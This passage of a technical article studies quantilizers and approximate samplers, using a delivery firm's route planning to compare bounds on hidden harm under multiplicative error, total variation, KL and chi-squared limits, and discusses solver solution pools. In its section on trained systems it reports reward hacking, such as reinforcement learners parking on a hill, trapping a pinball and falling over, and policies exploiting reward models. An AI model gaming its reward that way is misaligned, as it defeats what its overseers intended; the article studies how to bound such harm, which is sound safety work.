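UniSamp uses a single number of constraints and a different final draw. With ε = 0.3, it aims for cells of about 200 solutions and accepts any cell with up to 802. It then lists the cell's solutions, draws a whole number from 1 to 802, and returns the solution at that position. If the number drawn is larger than the number of solutions in the cell, the run fails. Every solution in an accepted cell therefore has a 1/802 chance of being returned, whatever the cell's size. In UniGen, a solution in a cell of 26 is more than twice as likely to be returned as one in a cell of 62.

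The proof compares different solutions' chances of being in an accepted cell. Given that a solution is in the selected cell, the probability that the cell is small enough is between (1 − δ)(1 − 1/400) and 1. The first factor allows for a chance δ that the approximate count is off by more than a factor of √2, and the second for an unusually large cell. At ε = 0.3, δ is 0.075 and the lower limit is 0.923. Since this probability lies between 0.923 and 1 for every solution, none can be sampled with more than 1/0.923, or 1.084, times its probability under uniform sampling. The proof therefore limits the firm's expected cost to about £108 a day, compared with £130 if the bound is calculated from the tolerance ε alone.

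The drawback is a high failure rate. Delannoy and Meel prove only that the sampler succeeds with probability at least 0.05. In their tests the success rate was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, so getting a plan typically takes four or five runs.

### Which problems these samplers can handle

Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in the 1980s how to sample a formula's solutions using a program that counts them. Their sampler fixes the variables one at a time. If 30% of the solutions have the first variable false, it sets that variable to false with probability 0.3, then counts again among the solutions that remain. Exact counts make the draw uniform, but the errors in approximate counts multiply from one variable to the next. For a formula with n variables, the sampler therefore needs each of its about 2n counts to be accurate to within a factor of about 1 + 1/n.

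Delannoy and Meel compared this method with UniSamp on 562 formulas from areas such as circuit design, planning and logistics. The older method exceeded the limit of one hour per formula on 544 of them, while UniSamp produced samples for all 562. The largest formula for which they give details had 188,361 variables and took about five minutes per sample.

UniGen3 is a faster descendant of UniGen. Soos, Gocht and Meel, in *Tinted, Detached, and Lazy CNF-XOR solving*, found that such programs spend over 99% of their time inside the SAT solver, so they made the solver quicker at handling parity constraints. They also reused solutions between attempts. Adding a constraint to a cell produces a smaller cell within it, so the program can check which of its existing solutions are in the smaller cell before searching for more.

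With 5,000 seconds per formula, UniGen3 finished 1,063 of 1,896 test formulas. Its predecessor, UniGen2, finished 360, or 1,012 with a more modern solver. The number of variables in a formula is a poor predictor of its difficulty. UniGen3 drew 500 samples from a formula with 395,951 variables in about 15 minutes, but timed out on one with 849.

One reason is that a few variables often determine all the others. If the program knows such a set, called an independent support, it can build its parity constraints from those variables alone. The largest formula in UniGen's tests had 486,193 variables but an independent support of only 31 variables, so an average constraint contained 16 variables rather than about 243,000. Leaving out most variables without using an independent support would also speed up the solver, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

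Fast settings can also loosen the bound. Soos and colleagues ran UniGen3 with ε = 16, which multiplies the exact quantilizer's bound by 17, to £1,700 a day. Users may easily misread the tolerance, too. The documentation for PySAT's *UniGen almost-uniform sampler*, which makes UniGen3 available in Python, lists a default epsilon of 0.8. Soos and colleagues used this value for approximate counting, but it is below the smallest value that UniGen's theorem allows for sampling. A user who put 0.8 into (1 + ε)/q would get a limit of £180 a day, which the theorem does not support.

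### Building the whole quantilizer

The firm still has to find the driving time that separates the best 1% of plans from the rest. It can estimate the total number of valid plans with an approximate counter, then add a limit on driving time to the formula and count again. It lowers the limit if the second count is more than 1% of the first, raises it if the count is less, and repeats until the estimated share is 1%. Then it gives the sampler the formula with that limit.

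Suppose the counter is accurate to within a factor of 1 + θ. It may overestimate the number of plans below the limit by this factor and underestimate the total by the same factor. The true share of near-optimal plans could then be as low as q/(1 + θ)². Even an exact sampler would have a density ratio of up to (1 + θ)²/q, and the sampler's own error multiplies this again:

R ≤ (1 + ε)·(1 + θ)²/q

The table applies this to the million-plan example. The last column multiplies each bound by 3.24 because it uses θ = 0.8, the tolerance in the tests by Soos and colleagues.

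| Sampler | Factor from sampling | Bound with an exact threshold | Bound with a threshold from approximate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | £100 | £324 |
| UniSamp, ε = 0.3 | 1.3 | £130 | £421 |
| UniGen, ε = 6, dispatcher's plan after a failure | 7 | £700 | £2,268 |
| UniGen, ε = 6, rerun after a failure | 11.3 | £1,129 | £3,658 |
| UniGen3, ε = 16, ignoring failures | 17 | £1,700 | £5,508 |

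The firm can recover the factor of 3.24 by aiming for an estimated share of 3.24%, which guarantees that the true share is at least 1%. It may then lose some proxy utility, because the true share could be as high as 10.5%.

More accurate counts avoid most of this loss. Delannoy and Meel describe a standard way to get them, which is to write out the formula several times, with new variables each time, and count the solutions of the combined formula. If the original formula has N solutions, ten copies combined have N¹⁰. If the combined count is within a factor of 2 of the true value, its tenth root is within a factor of 1.072 of N. With UniSamp, the limit in the last column would drop from £421 to about £149, but the solver would have to work on a formula ten times as long.

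A counter's result also occasionally falls outside its tolerance. The theorems for UniGen and UniSamp allow for this in the counts those samplers use to choose the number of parity constraints, but the count that sets the threshold needs a separate allowance. If a bad count made the threshold so strict that only the ten harmful plans passed, the expected cost would be £100,000 a day. A one-in-five chance of such an error would add £20,000 to the bound. The firm can reduce this chance quickly by repeating the count and taking the median. If the total chance of a bad count anywhere in the search is at most one in 100,000, such errors add no more than £1 to the bound.

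### Base distributions that are not uniform

So far γ has been uniform over the valid plans, but a base distribution that imitates dispatchers will favour some plans over others. Suppose dispatchers usually avoid the old bridge, so each of the ten harmful plans has a probability of one in ten million under γ rather than one in a million. The expected cost of γ is then 10p a day, and an exact 0.01-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most £10. A sampler that draws uniformly from the 10,000 near-optimal plans still has an expected cost of £100, because it ignores how rarely dispatchers choose the harmful plans. Its R is 1,000 rather than 100.

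The sampler therefore has to draw plans in proportion to their weights under γ. According to *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (2015), hashing-based counters and samplers can do this under mild assumptions about the weights. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (Meel, 2017) develops one such sampler, WeightGen. The cells now need roughly equal total weight, and the program picks a plan from the listed cell in proportion to its weight. Sampling becomes harder as the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows, because a single heavy plan can make up most of its cell's weight.

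If the weights do not vary much, the firm can also draw plans almost uniformly and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Undersampling can then increase expected harm too, because if the sampler returns high-weight, harmless plans too rarely, harmful plans make up a larger share of those the firm accepts. Oversampling and undersampling together multiply the bound by up to (1 + ε)², which is 1.69 for ε = 0.3.

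Another approach represents a plan's weight by repetition. The firm adds extra variables to the formula so that a plan with three times the weight of another has three times as many satisfying assignments. A uniform sampler then returns that plan three times as often. Repetition can also happen by accident, which distorts the distribution.

### Designs with many encodings

A sampler such as UniGen is almost uniform over satisfying assignments, but the firm cares about what the vans do, and several assignments can encode the same real plan. With ten identical vans, a plan that uses all ten on different routes has 3,628,800 encodings, one for each way of assigning vans to routes. A plan that uses only five has 30,240. A sampler that is perfectly uniform over assignments would therefore return the first plan 120 times as often as the second.

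Unused choices in the model have the same effect. Suppose the formula has ten yes-or-no variables for optional waiting times that don't affect what the drivers do. On most plans the schedule is so tight that all ten must be "no". The harmful plans use the bridge, which saves enough time to leave all ten variables free, so each of these plans has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, encodings. The ten harmful plans then have 10,240 encodings in total, while the other 9,990 near-optimal plans have one each. A sampler that is exactly uniform over encodings would choose a harmful plan 51% of the time, at an expected cost of about £50,600 a day.

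If γ were defined as uniform over encodings, the quantilizer's bound would hold relative to that γ. But this γ has an expected cost of about £1,000 a day instead of £1, so it is not the distribution the firm had reason to trust.

If the extra encodings come from variables that do not matter, the firm can sample only over the variables that do. Soos and colleagues let the user choose these variables, and so does PySAT. The program applies parity constraints only to the chosen variables and treats two assignments that agree on them as the same solution. Helper variables that a standard translation adds to a formula do not need to be excluded, because the other variables determine their values.

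This does not help with the identical vans, because the variables that assign vans to routes are part of the plan. The firm could instead number the routes and require that van 1 take the lowest-numbered one, van 2 the next, and so on, with any idle vans last. Each plan would then have exactly one encoding. A rule that removes only some duplicates may still leave some plans with more encodings than others. If the firm can calculate how many encodings a plan has, it can also accept each sampled plan with a probability inversely proportional to that number.

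### Repeated decisions

A small error in each draw can become large over a series of draws. If the system makes T separate choices, each with a density ratio at most (1 + ε)/q, a particular sequence of choices can be up to ((1 + ε)/q)^T times as likely as under γ.

The bridge collapses if a heavy van crosses it seven days in a row. An exact 0.1-quantilizer can make this up to ten million times as likely as it is under γ, and sampling error with ε = 0.8 can multiply that factor by up to 1.8⁷, or about 61. If γ sends a heavy van across on 2% of days, the probability of seven crossings in a given week can rise from about one in 780 billion to about one in 1,300.

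If the firm draws the whole week's plan at once, the sampling error applies only once, so the collapse is at most 18 times as likely as under γ. Alternatively, the firm can reduce ε. It would have to be about 0.0028 to keep the total effect of the sampling error below a factor of 2 over 250 working days. UniSamp could achieve this with cells of around 700 solutions, but the factor of 1/q would still compound from day to day.

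This compounding does not occur if each day's damage depends only on that day's plan and the damages add up, as when a van breaks a kerb each time it takes a certain corner. Expected total damage is then the sum of the expected daily damages. Each of these is at most (1 + ε)/q times its value under γ, so the same factor bounds the total. If expected damage under γ is £1 a day, then over 250 days it is £250 under γ and at most 180 times that, or £45,000, under a 0.01-quantilizer with ε = 0.8.

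This argument does not require the draws to be independent, so it also covers UniGen2's practice of saving time by taking several solutions from one cell. Those solutions can safely be used on successive days if the total harm is the sum of each day's harm. If the harm depends on how the days' solutions combine, making new parity constraints for every draw is safer, because the constraints guarantee independence for only three solutions at a time.

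Many real kinds of damage fall between these two cases. If damage depends on at most seven consecutive days, the firm can add up the expected damage over all seven-day periods in the year. Each period has a factor of at most ((1 + ε)/q)⁷, so the exponent stays at seven however long the system runs. To use this result, the firm has to know how long the effects of a decision last, and its model may be missing that too. If each crossing left a permanent crack, every crossing since the system started could contribute to the collapse.

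## Do weaker measures of closeness give the same protection?

A bound on multiplicative error limits the probability of every plan. Many samplers have a weaker guarantee that limits only the overall distance between their output distribution and its target. Most methods for training AI systems also control some kind of average. A harmful plan can then be thousands of times more likely than it should be with little effect on the overall distance or average. Whether this matters depends on what the firm knows about the hidden cost, such as whether it has a maximum.

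### Total variation distance

Let Q again be the distribution of the exact q-quantilizer and P the selection distribution. If the total variation distance between them is δ, no event's probability differs by more than δ, so for any set A of harmful plans

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + δ ≤ γ(A)/q + δ

In the million-plan example, a sampler with δ = 0.01 could move 1% of its probability from harmless plans to harmful ones. This would raise the chance of a harmful plan from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the expected cost from £100 to £1,100 a day.

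If no plan costs more than C, the expected cost under P is at most the expected cost under Q plus δC. Choosing a safer base distribution γ does not reduce the δC term. If the firm found a base distribution under which the harmful plans were a thousand times rarer, the exact quantilizer's expected cost would fall from £100 to 10p a day, but the sampler's could still be just over £1,000. If no maximum cost is known, total variation distance gives no limit on the expected cost.

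Imitation has a similar weakness. A program that learns from dispatchers' records is usually trained to maximize the probability it gives to the recorded plans. This penalizes it for making a recorded plan too unlikely, but hardly at all for adding plans of its own. If it drew its plan from γ 99% of the time and returned a harmful plan the other 1%, its average log-probability on the records would be only about 0.01 lower than a perfect imitator's, but its expected cost would be about £1,001 a day instead of £1.

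### Averages of the density ratio

Two other common measures are averages of the density ratio P(a)/γ(a). The chi-squared divergence is the average, under γ, of the squared difference between this ratio and 1:

χ²(P‖γ) = Σ γ(a)·[P(a)/γ(a) − 1]²

It equals the mean squared ratio under γ, minus 1. For an exact q-quantilizer the mean squared ratio is 1/q, because the ratio is 1/q on a share q of γ and zero elsewhere.

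The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on harm:

E_P[c] = E_γ[(P/γ)·c] ≤ √(mean squared ratio) · √(E_γ[c²])

For a set A of harmful plans, P(A) is therefore at most the square root of the product of the mean squared ratio and γ(A). Taking a square root makes a small probability much larger. With a mean squared ratio of 10, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance under γ can have a chance of about 0.3% under P.

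The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, this time under P:

D = Σ P(a)·ln[P(a)/γ(a)]

For an exact q-quantilizer it is ln(1/q). The limit on harm follows from the fact that an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. For any t above zero,

t·E_P[c] − D = E_P[ln(e^(tc)·γ/P)] ≤ ln E_γ[e^(tc)]

and so

E_P[c] ≤ (D + ln E_γ[e^(tc)])/t

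This is useful only if the average of e^(tc) under γ is finite for some t, which requires large costs to become exponentially rare. Statisticians call such a distribution light-tailed. If the cost is 1 for plans in A and 0 for all others, setting t to ln(1 + 1/γ(A)) gives

P(A) ≤ (D + ln 2)/ln(1 + 1/γ(A))

The denominator grows only with the logarithm of how rare the accident is. For a one-in-a-million accident and a KL divergence of ln 10, this limit is 22%. The exact worst case is 20%.

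The table compares the measures for that accident and for one that is a million times rarer.

| Limit on the system | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million accident | Highest chance of a one-in-a-trillion accident | What a limit on expected cost requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio of 10 | 0.001% | 0.000000001% | Average cost under γ |
| Mean squared ratio of 10 | about 0.3% | about 0.0003% | Average squared cost under γ |
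| KL divergence of ln 10 | about 20% | about 9.5% | Light-tailed costs under γ |
| Total variation distance of 0.01 from a 0.1-quantilizer | about 1% | about 1% | Maximum cost |

An exact 0.1-quantilizer reaches but does not exceed the first three limits. Capping the ratio at 10 also guarantees a mean squared ratio of at most 10 and a KL divergence of at most ln 10, but those two limits do not guarantee the cap. If the accident becomes a million times rarer under the base distribution, its highest possible chance only halves under the KL limit and barely changes under the total variation limit.

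Measures that average over plans can understate the expected cost, as the biased solver from the million-plan example shows. Its expected cost is £50,000 a day. Its KL divergence from γ is about 7.4, the same as for an exact quantilizer that draws from the best 632 plans, whose expected cost is at most £1,582 a day. Its mean squared ratio is about 25,000, the same as for an exact quantilizer with 40 plans, whose expected cost is at most £25,000 a day. Only the largest ratio, which matches an exact quantilizer with 20 plans, gives a limit as high as the solver's expected cost.

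### Costs with heavy tails

The requirement for light tails matters in practice because a KL penalty is the usual safeguard when developers train a language model on human feedback. They train it to score highly with a reward model, while penalizing its KL divergence from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model. There are then policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the high rewards come from errors in the reward model, these policies may be no more useful than the original.

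The same construction also applies to hidden costs. Suppose that under γ the cost exceeds £x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. The expected cost is then £1.50, and the probability of a cost above £1 million is 10⁻¹⁸. Now suppose the system raises that probability to 1 in 100,000 and otherwise follows γ. Costs above £1 million average £1.5 million, so the expected cost rises by £15 to £16.50, 11 times its value under γ, but the system's KL divergence from γ is about 0.0003. If the system instead raises the probability of a cost above £1 billion to 1 in 100 million, the expected cost is again £16.50 and the KL divergence is below one in a million.

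Chi-squared divergence easily detects this change, since the mean squared ratio in the first version is about 100 million. But it also gives no limit on the expected cost if the average squared cost under γ is infinite. A cap on the density ratio gives a limit as long as the average cost under γ is finite.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) with two open reward models. They used one of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat as well. The scores of Llama's texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for inputs that Starling would score very highly. A policy that returned the top-scoring input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama's usual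 output but gain only about 0.026 in average reward, so this was an inefficient way to exploit the reward model.

These results are mildly reassuring about those reward models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. They provide little evidence about hidden costs, which the reward by definition omits. For example, a delivery firm's measured driving times could have a light-tailed distribution even if its accidents have a heavy-tailed one.

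Light-tailed errors also don't guarantee good results. Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility can grow without limit as the penalty weakens, but only if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. In their counterexample without independence, true utility follows a normal distribution with mean zero, and the reward model makes errors only on outputs whose true utility is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from those mediocre outputs, so selecting for high scores yields an average true utility of zero.

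Heavy tails can also make an exact quantilizer useless, even though its limit on harm still holds. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that, much like a quantilizer, picks at random from outputs above a reward threshold. If errors in the reward are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true utility back to that of the base distribution. In that case, a very small q weakens the guarantee without making the outputs better on average than those of the base distribution.

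### Making the additive error small enough

A total variation guarantee becomes a multiplicative one if the error is small enough. Suppose the target is uniform over N solutions and the total variation distance from it is at most ε/N. Returning one particular solution is also an event, so its probability can differ from 1/N by at most ε/N. It is therefore at most (1 + ε)/N, which is the upper limit that the quantilizer's bound needs. (The lower limit is (1 − ε)/N, marginally weaker than the 1/(1 + ε) in the definition of multiplicative error. The firm must also discard any output that γ could never produce.)

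For the 10,000 near-optimal plans and ε = 0.01, the distance would have to be at most 10⁻⁶. For a problem with 2¹⁰⁰ solutions, it would have to be at most about 8 × 10⁻³³. Whether a sampler can get this close depends on how its running time grows as the distance shrinks. If the time is proportional to log(1/distance), reaching 8 × 10⁻³³ takes about 16 times as long as reaching 0.01. If it is proportional to 1/distance, it takes about 10³⁰ times as long.

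Many samplers based on Markov chains are in the first group. Such a sampler starts from one solution, repeatedly changes it at random, and returns the result after a set number of steps. Once the chain is reasonably close to its target, each further batch of a fixed number of steps at least halves the total variation distance. For 2ⁿ solutions, the conversion adds only about n batches. This is practical if the batches are short, but on some problems a chain may need impractically many steps to get close to its target.

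A recent sampler for random k-SAT formulas does not allow the conversion. These formulas consist of randomly generated clauses, each requiring at least one of k variables or their negations to be true. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that the sampler's expected running time grows only slightly faster than n², where n is the number of variables. The theorem applies when k is at least 2²⁰, about a million, and the formula has at most 2^k/k¹⁶ clauses per variable.

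For a formula with n variables, the sampler can reach a total variation distance of n^(−B), where B is any fixed number. But these formulas typically have exponentially many solutions, so the conversion needs an exponentially small distance. With ten million variables and B = 3, the sampler could reach a distance of 10⁻²¹, while the conversion would need about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. An earlier sampler for similarly dense formulas can reach smaller distances, but its running time grows as a power of n/ε, where ε is the distance, so it would take exponentially long to reach the one the conversion needs. He et al. also discuss an exact sampler for a related class of problems, but its conditions fail for formulas this dense.

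This limitation hardly matters for a firm with bounded costs. If no plan can do more than £100,000 of damage, a total variation distance of 10⁻²¹ adds far less than a penny to the expected cost, even over a very long time. The conversion matters only if the firm cannot name a maximum cost, or if the maximum is so large that multiplying it by 10⁻²¹ still gives a worrying number.

### The same problem in differential privacy

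Researchers in differential privacy also need a bound on the density ratio, but they use it to protect individuals' data. Suppose a hospital publishes a statistical model fitted to its patients' records. The fitting procedure satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if changing one patient's record never makes any set of outputs more than e^ε times as likely. The output distribution for the changed records corresponds to γ, and e^ε corresponds to R.

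One way to meet this standard is to draw the published model at random from a suitable distribution. Exact draws are often too slow, so the hospital might use a sampler with a total variation error of ξ. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy*, explain that this provides only approximate privacy. The probability of a set of outputs may now exceed e^ε times its value for the changed records by an additional

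δ = (1 + e^ε)·ξ

One ξ comes from the sampler's error on the original records, and the other comes from its error on the changed records and is multiplied by e^ε.

With ε = 1 and ξ = 0.001, δ is about 0.0037, and the definition puts no limit on how much the output may reveal in the cases δ allows for. A procedure that published one patient's entire record once in 300 runs could satisfy the definition. For the same reason, a sampler within 0.01 of the exact quantilizer can send a van over the bridge once in every hundred draws.

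*Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2022) gives an example with continuous outputs. The target is uniform between 0 and 1, but the sampler puts 1% of its probability on an interval of length 0.01·e⁻¹⁰⁰. The total variation distance between them is at most 0.02, yet the sampler's density on that interval is about 3 × 10⁴³ times the target's.

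Their remedy smooths out such spikes. The algorithm takes a sample with a tiny total variation error, moves it a short random distance, and stretches the result slightly away from the centre of the allowed region. If the new point is still inside the region, the algorithm returns it with probability one half. If it doesn't return the point, it starts again with a new sample. The random move spreads the probability in a spike over a much larger volume, but it barely affects the target distribution because the target's density changes only gradually.

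The initial error has to be exponentially small in the number of dimensions, since a small ball fills an exponentially small share of a high-dimensional region. But the running time of samplers for these problems grows with log(1/error), so they can reach an error that small. Mangoubi and Vishnoi therefore achieve a ratio within a factor e^ε of 1 in time polynomial in log(1/ε). The running time of an earlier method, a random walk on a grid, grew roughly as 1/ε².

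Lin and colleagues also start from an exponentially small total variation error. They use it to prove that every approximate sample can be paired with an exact sample a short distance away. They then add enough noise to hide that distance, which restores pure privacy.

Both methods rely on nearby outputs being about equally acceptable. Delivery plans lack this property, because changing a single stop in a harmless plan may route it over the weak bridge.

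### What happens in trained systems

Most of the evidence on approximate guarantees comes from reinforcement learning and language models, where the true target distribution is usually out of reach.

In Carey's 2019 experiments, quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learners but clearly beat imitation only once. In the car task, the stated reward was distance to the right, so the ordinary learner parked on the right-hand hill and never reached the finishing line. In the hopping robot task, the learner was rewarded for leaning forward, and it fell over. In pinball, it trapped the ball between two bumpers, where the ball could bounce indefinitely.

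Carey built each quantilizer by training neural networks to imitate the best-scoring fraction q of human games. The data included 901 recorded games for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. At q = 0.01, the pinball quantilizer learned from only about four games and the robot quantilizer from 38. The robot was the only clear success, but three tasks are too few to show that the amount of data was the reason.

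The robot's controller used the average movement that its networks predicted for each joint, instead of drawing movements at random. If half the demonstrators had bent a joint and half had straightened it, the average would have kept the joint still, which none of them did. Such an action has zero probability under the base distribution, so the density ratio is unbounded. So although the experiments show that imitating the best games can work fairly well, they do not test Taylor's theorem.

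Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, chose a measure of closeness to suit their assumption about the reward. They assume that the stated reward and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations that a trusted base policy encounters. They then prove that a trained policy's true reward exceeds that of the base policy by at least

(1/r)·[gain in stated reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

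where they measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy. Chi-squared divergence appears here because a correlation, like the average squared cost in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, concerns squared deviations under the base policy.

The divergence in this formula compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Comparing only the actions they choose in a given situation can miss harm that builds up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

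Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on chi-squared and KL divergence in five environments, with five training runs for each setting. The table gives the median true reward and, for the penalties, the standard deviation across runs. The traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands, and higher rewards are better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
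|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −1.15 ± 0.05 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −11.17 ± 0.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | −47.6 ± 0.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 ± 0.17 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |

In the tomato-watering game, the median was 6.86 with the KL penalty and 9.17 with the chi-squared penalty. Elsewhere the two penalties gave similar results, and both did far better than training without a penalty. When the penalty compared only the situations the policies reached and ignored their actions, KL did better than chi-squared in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The weaker measure, KL, therefore gave most of the protection that chi-squared gave in these tests. But the table shows results at the best penalty strength for each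 method, which the researchers identified from the true reward, and a designer who lacked the true reward could not do this.

In a follow-up study, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the stated reward. Their objective again includes a chi-squared divergence. A practical weakness is that if the policy reaches a state the base policy never reaches, the worst reward there can be arbitrarily bad, as with a plan that has zero probability under γ.

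Neither group can calculate the density ratio directly, so both estimate it with a discriminator, a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. In the original method, the discriminator received only a few updates in each round of training, so its estimates were inaccurate. Liu and colleagues found that the resulting policies still visited places the base policy never reached. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case reward.

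Even a well-trained discriminator may miss rare events. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator's estimated ratios stayed small for every policy. Liu and colleagues note that this might be because it could not recognize rare behaviour outside the base policy's range. They also prove a bound on the discriminator's average error. The bound shrinks at best with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it can take 16 times as much data. Because the error is averaged over situations that the base policy visits, the bound gives very little assurance about the rare situations in which a large ratio would do the most harm.

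Huang and colleagues proposed an alternative to best-of-N sampling for language models that uses a chi-squared penalty. It multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to how far the answer's estimated reward exceeds a threshold. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the penalty strength is 0.1, no answer becomes more than about 11 times as likely as it was under the original model. With a KL penalty of the same strength, the factor grows exponentially with the reward, so a rare high-scoring answer could become up to 22,000 times as likely.

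They tested both methods with up to 8,192 answers per question from the language model Phi-3-Mini. On the school maths problems, with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the chi-squared method changed it by 0.9% (±0.9%). With the two largest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by 12% to 13%, with best-of-N slightly ahead. Many of the differences across all the tests were not statistically significant.

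Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because an answer to these problems is either right or wrong. The ideal policy therefore draws from the correct answers in proportion to their original probabilities. Its density ratio is the same for every correct answer, just as an exact quantilizer's is the same for every near-optimal plan. The average and largest ratios are then equal, which removes the theoretical advantage of the chi-squared method. The researchers expect a bigger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs.

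### When a weaker measure is enough

Averages are more practical because developers can estimate them and train against them. A developer can compute the probability a language model assigns to any answer it gives. To estimate the KL divergence between a trained model and the original, the developer averages the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the original's over the trained model's own answers. The largest ratio, however, may belong to an answer the trained model has never produced. A developer who insisted on a proven cap on the ratio might have no way to train the system, and the results of Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty is much better than no penalty.

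A weaker measure also suffices when no single outcome can be very bad. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* evaluates a language model by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to one from the original model. A disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly worse answer. Changing the model's output distribution by a total variation distance of δ therefore changes its win rate by at most δ.

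Measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This differs from the result of Huang and colleagues for expected reward, because their proof used rare answers with very large errors in reward, which hardly affect a win rate. Win rate is therefore reasonable for judging a chatbot's style, but not for judging a system that might break a bridge.

The same paper uses a measure that combines a cap on the ratio with an allowance for exceptions. For a chosen cap M, it adds up only the excess above the cap:

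E_M(P‖γ) = Σ γ(a)·max(P(a)/γ(a) − M, 0)

Privacy researchers call this the hockey-stick divergence, and approximate differential privacy requires it to be at most δ when M is e^ε. If no plan costs more than C, it limits the expected cost to

E_P[c] ≤ M·E_γ[c] + C·E_M(P‖γ)

The first term covers the part of P that is within the cap, and the second is the harm if the rest does the maximum damage. A sampler within 0.01 of the exact 0.01-quantilizer has an excess of at most 0.01 above a cap of 100, which gives the £1,100 limit again.

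*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that exact quantilization with q = 1/M is the best strategy for a system that maximizes its estimated reward minus a penalty equal to this excess times the largest possible reward. Picking at random from the best k of N draws, with N/k equal to M, approximates this strategy. The guaranteed win rate of this approximation does not fall as N grows.

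For the delivery firm, the combined measure separates two terms that total variation distance alone mixes together. The firm can make the first term small by choosing a safe base distribution. The second depends on how often the sampler exceeds the cap and how much damage a single plan can do. With a maximum cost of £100,000, keeping the second term at or below £1 a day requires an excess of at most one in 100,000.

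## What distribution do solution pools and solver enumeration produce?

Commercial optimization solvers can return a solution pool, the set of solutions that the solver keeps or enumerates during or after its search. For a firm that already owns a solver, picking a plan at random from this pool is easier than using a specialized sampler. The random pick resembles quantilizing, but solution pools are designed for other purposes, and the bound on expected harm depends on the pool's size and how the solver filled it.

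### How a pool fills up

Branch and bound, the standard method for mixed-integer programs, begins by letting the whole-number variables take fractional values. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and no valid plan can have a shorter driving time than its solution. If the solution sends half a van to the bakery, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one where the van goes to the bakery and one where it does not, and relaxes each. Whenever it finds a valid plan that is better than the best so far, it records the plan and discards every branch that cannot contain a better one. When no branches are left, the best recorded plan is optimal.

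Discarding branches saves a lot of time, but it also means the solver misses most of the near-optimal plans. Once the solver has a plan that takes 500 minutes, it drops any branch whose relaxed solution takes 501, even if that branch contains thousands of valid 501-minute plans. *Solution Pool*, a documentation page for Gurobi, one of the main commercial solvers, says that the extra solutions found by default are not systematic and depend on the exact path of the search. It also says that with default settings, the pool typically contains only solutions that improved on earlier ones. So if the search finds plans of 520, 505 and 500 minutes in that order, the pool contains all three, but if it finds the 500-minute plan first, the pool may contain nothing else.

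Users can ask Gurobi to keep searching. In search mode 1 it looks for more solutions, with no guarantee of their quality. Some valid plans may never turn up in this mode, because the solver simplifies the problem before it starts and may remove solutions as long as one optimal solution remains. In search mode 2 it looks systematically for the n best solutions, if necessary only those within a chosen gap of the optimum. If this search runs to completion, it has either found the n best or proved that fewer than n exist. (The user should also set the optimality tolerance to zero. Otherwise the pool may leave out plans that are slightly better than some it includes.)

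CPLEX, another commercial solver, has a function called populate, which keeps the search tree after finding an optimal solution and continues exploring it for others. Schulhof, Sukprasert and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Multiple Optimal Solutions to an Integer Linear Program by Random Perturbations*, tested it on 15 problems for which they knew the number of optimal solutions. When they set that number as the limit on solutions, populate found every optimum for 12 problems. Raising the limit completed two more, but for the last problem populate still found only one of 51 optima.

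Software companies offer solution pools mainly so that people can choose from them. AIMMS's *Solution Pool*, a guide for users of the company's modelling software, recommends the feature when some constraints are hard to write down or the objective is hard to quantify. A dispatcher who knows about the old bridge can look through a pool and reject the routes that cross it. A random pick doesn't use such knowledge, so its safety depends entirely on each route's probability of being picked.

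### Drawing from a fixed pool

Suppose γ is uniform over N plans, and the firm builds a pool S once and picks from it uniformly. Each plan in the pool has probability 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of plans in the pool, compared with 1/N under γ. The largest density ratio is therefore

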